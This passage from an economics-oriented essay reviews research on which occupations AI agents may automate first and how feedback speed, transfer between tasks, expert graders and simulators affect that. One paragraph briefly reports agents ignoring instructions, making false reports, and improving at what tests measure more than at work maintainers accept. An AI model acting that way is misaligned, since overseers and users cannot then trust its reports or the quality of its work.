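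Other measures of use are broader. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) matched O*NET tasks with "skills", sets of instructions for agents that people share on GitHub. The skills came mostly from technically sophisticated early adopters but covered nearly the full range of occupations. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of American workers and found that AI exposure scores explain only some of the differences in which tasks people use AI for.

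### Does fast feedback mean fast progress?

Agents that learn from outcomes might improve first at work like software and bookkeeping and last at work like management. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by looking at costs. A business will hand a task to an agent only if a person can check the result affordably. In the paper's model, checking gets much more expensive when feedback is slow, because it then depends on scarce experts with long experience. More computing power makes the work cheaper, but these experts still have limited time to check it.

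Even when work can be checked quickly, people may still have plenty to do. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) separates how verifiable a task is from how much of it is new, where "new" means that someone has to decide what the agent should do. For example, if a project would take a person 100 hours and 40% of it is new, then without automatic checks the person spends 40 hours on those decisions and perhaps another 10 reviewing the work. With perfect checks, the agent might correct half of its wrong guesses about the new parts, so the person would work 20 hours. But a project twice as long still takes twice as many human hours, because a test can reject a wrong answer without supplying the right one. The argument is theoretical, and the numbers here are invented.

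Transfer between tasks is the main reason to expect more even progress. For example, an agent that learns from refund requests to check a record before making a claim might do the same when it reads a contract. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data from one task can also improve performance on others. The order of automation then depends on how much data each task produces and which tasks help which. If the model economy eventually automates everything, the last stretch is always slow, and each halving of the share of tasks done by people takes longer than the one before.

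Evidence from software suggests that transfer has limits. Between two generations of Claude, more patches passed METR's tests, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of them. Ignored instructions and false reports also made up a growing share of the complaints that Tang and colleagues studied. Even within one occupation, agents improved fastest at what the tests measured, so it is doubtful that progress on tests alone would carry over fully to negotiation or management.

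Expert graders could remove the wait, since a lawyer can mark a contract on the day the agent drafts it. Their time is expensive, and FrontierCode used 40 hours of maintainers' time per task, but high-value work might justify the cost. A greater difficulty is that some of the experts on Shanteau's list, such as personnel selectors, could grade an agent's decisions immediately but never learned to make those decisions well themselves, because their own feedback was slow and ambiguous. Graders help most where experts already know what good work looks like, and they know this much better for a clear contract clause than for a corporate strategy.

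Training in simulated environments avoids waiting for real outcomes and causing real harm. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite reports of startups that build virtual workplaces, with an email inbox, a chat program and a web browser, to train agents for office jobs. Their index also gives high scores to power plant operators and railroad conductors. A simulator can reproduce a power plant from its physics and instruments, so an agent can learn from accidents without causing real ones. Sales and management are harder to simulate because the outcome depends on how people react, and simulated users have so far been imperfect substitutes for real ones.

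Fast feedback is therefore likely to give some kinds of work a lead, but simulators and graders could change which ones. Testing this directly would require repeated measurements of agents' work across many occupations, and *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) is a possible starting point. It identified 11,768 O*NET tasks where a language model might save at least 10% of the time, wrote realistic examples of them, and asked people with relevant work experience to evaluate AI's attempts. If researchers repeated this with each new generation of models, they could check whether scores rise faster on tasks with quick outcomes than on equally difficult tasks with slow ones.
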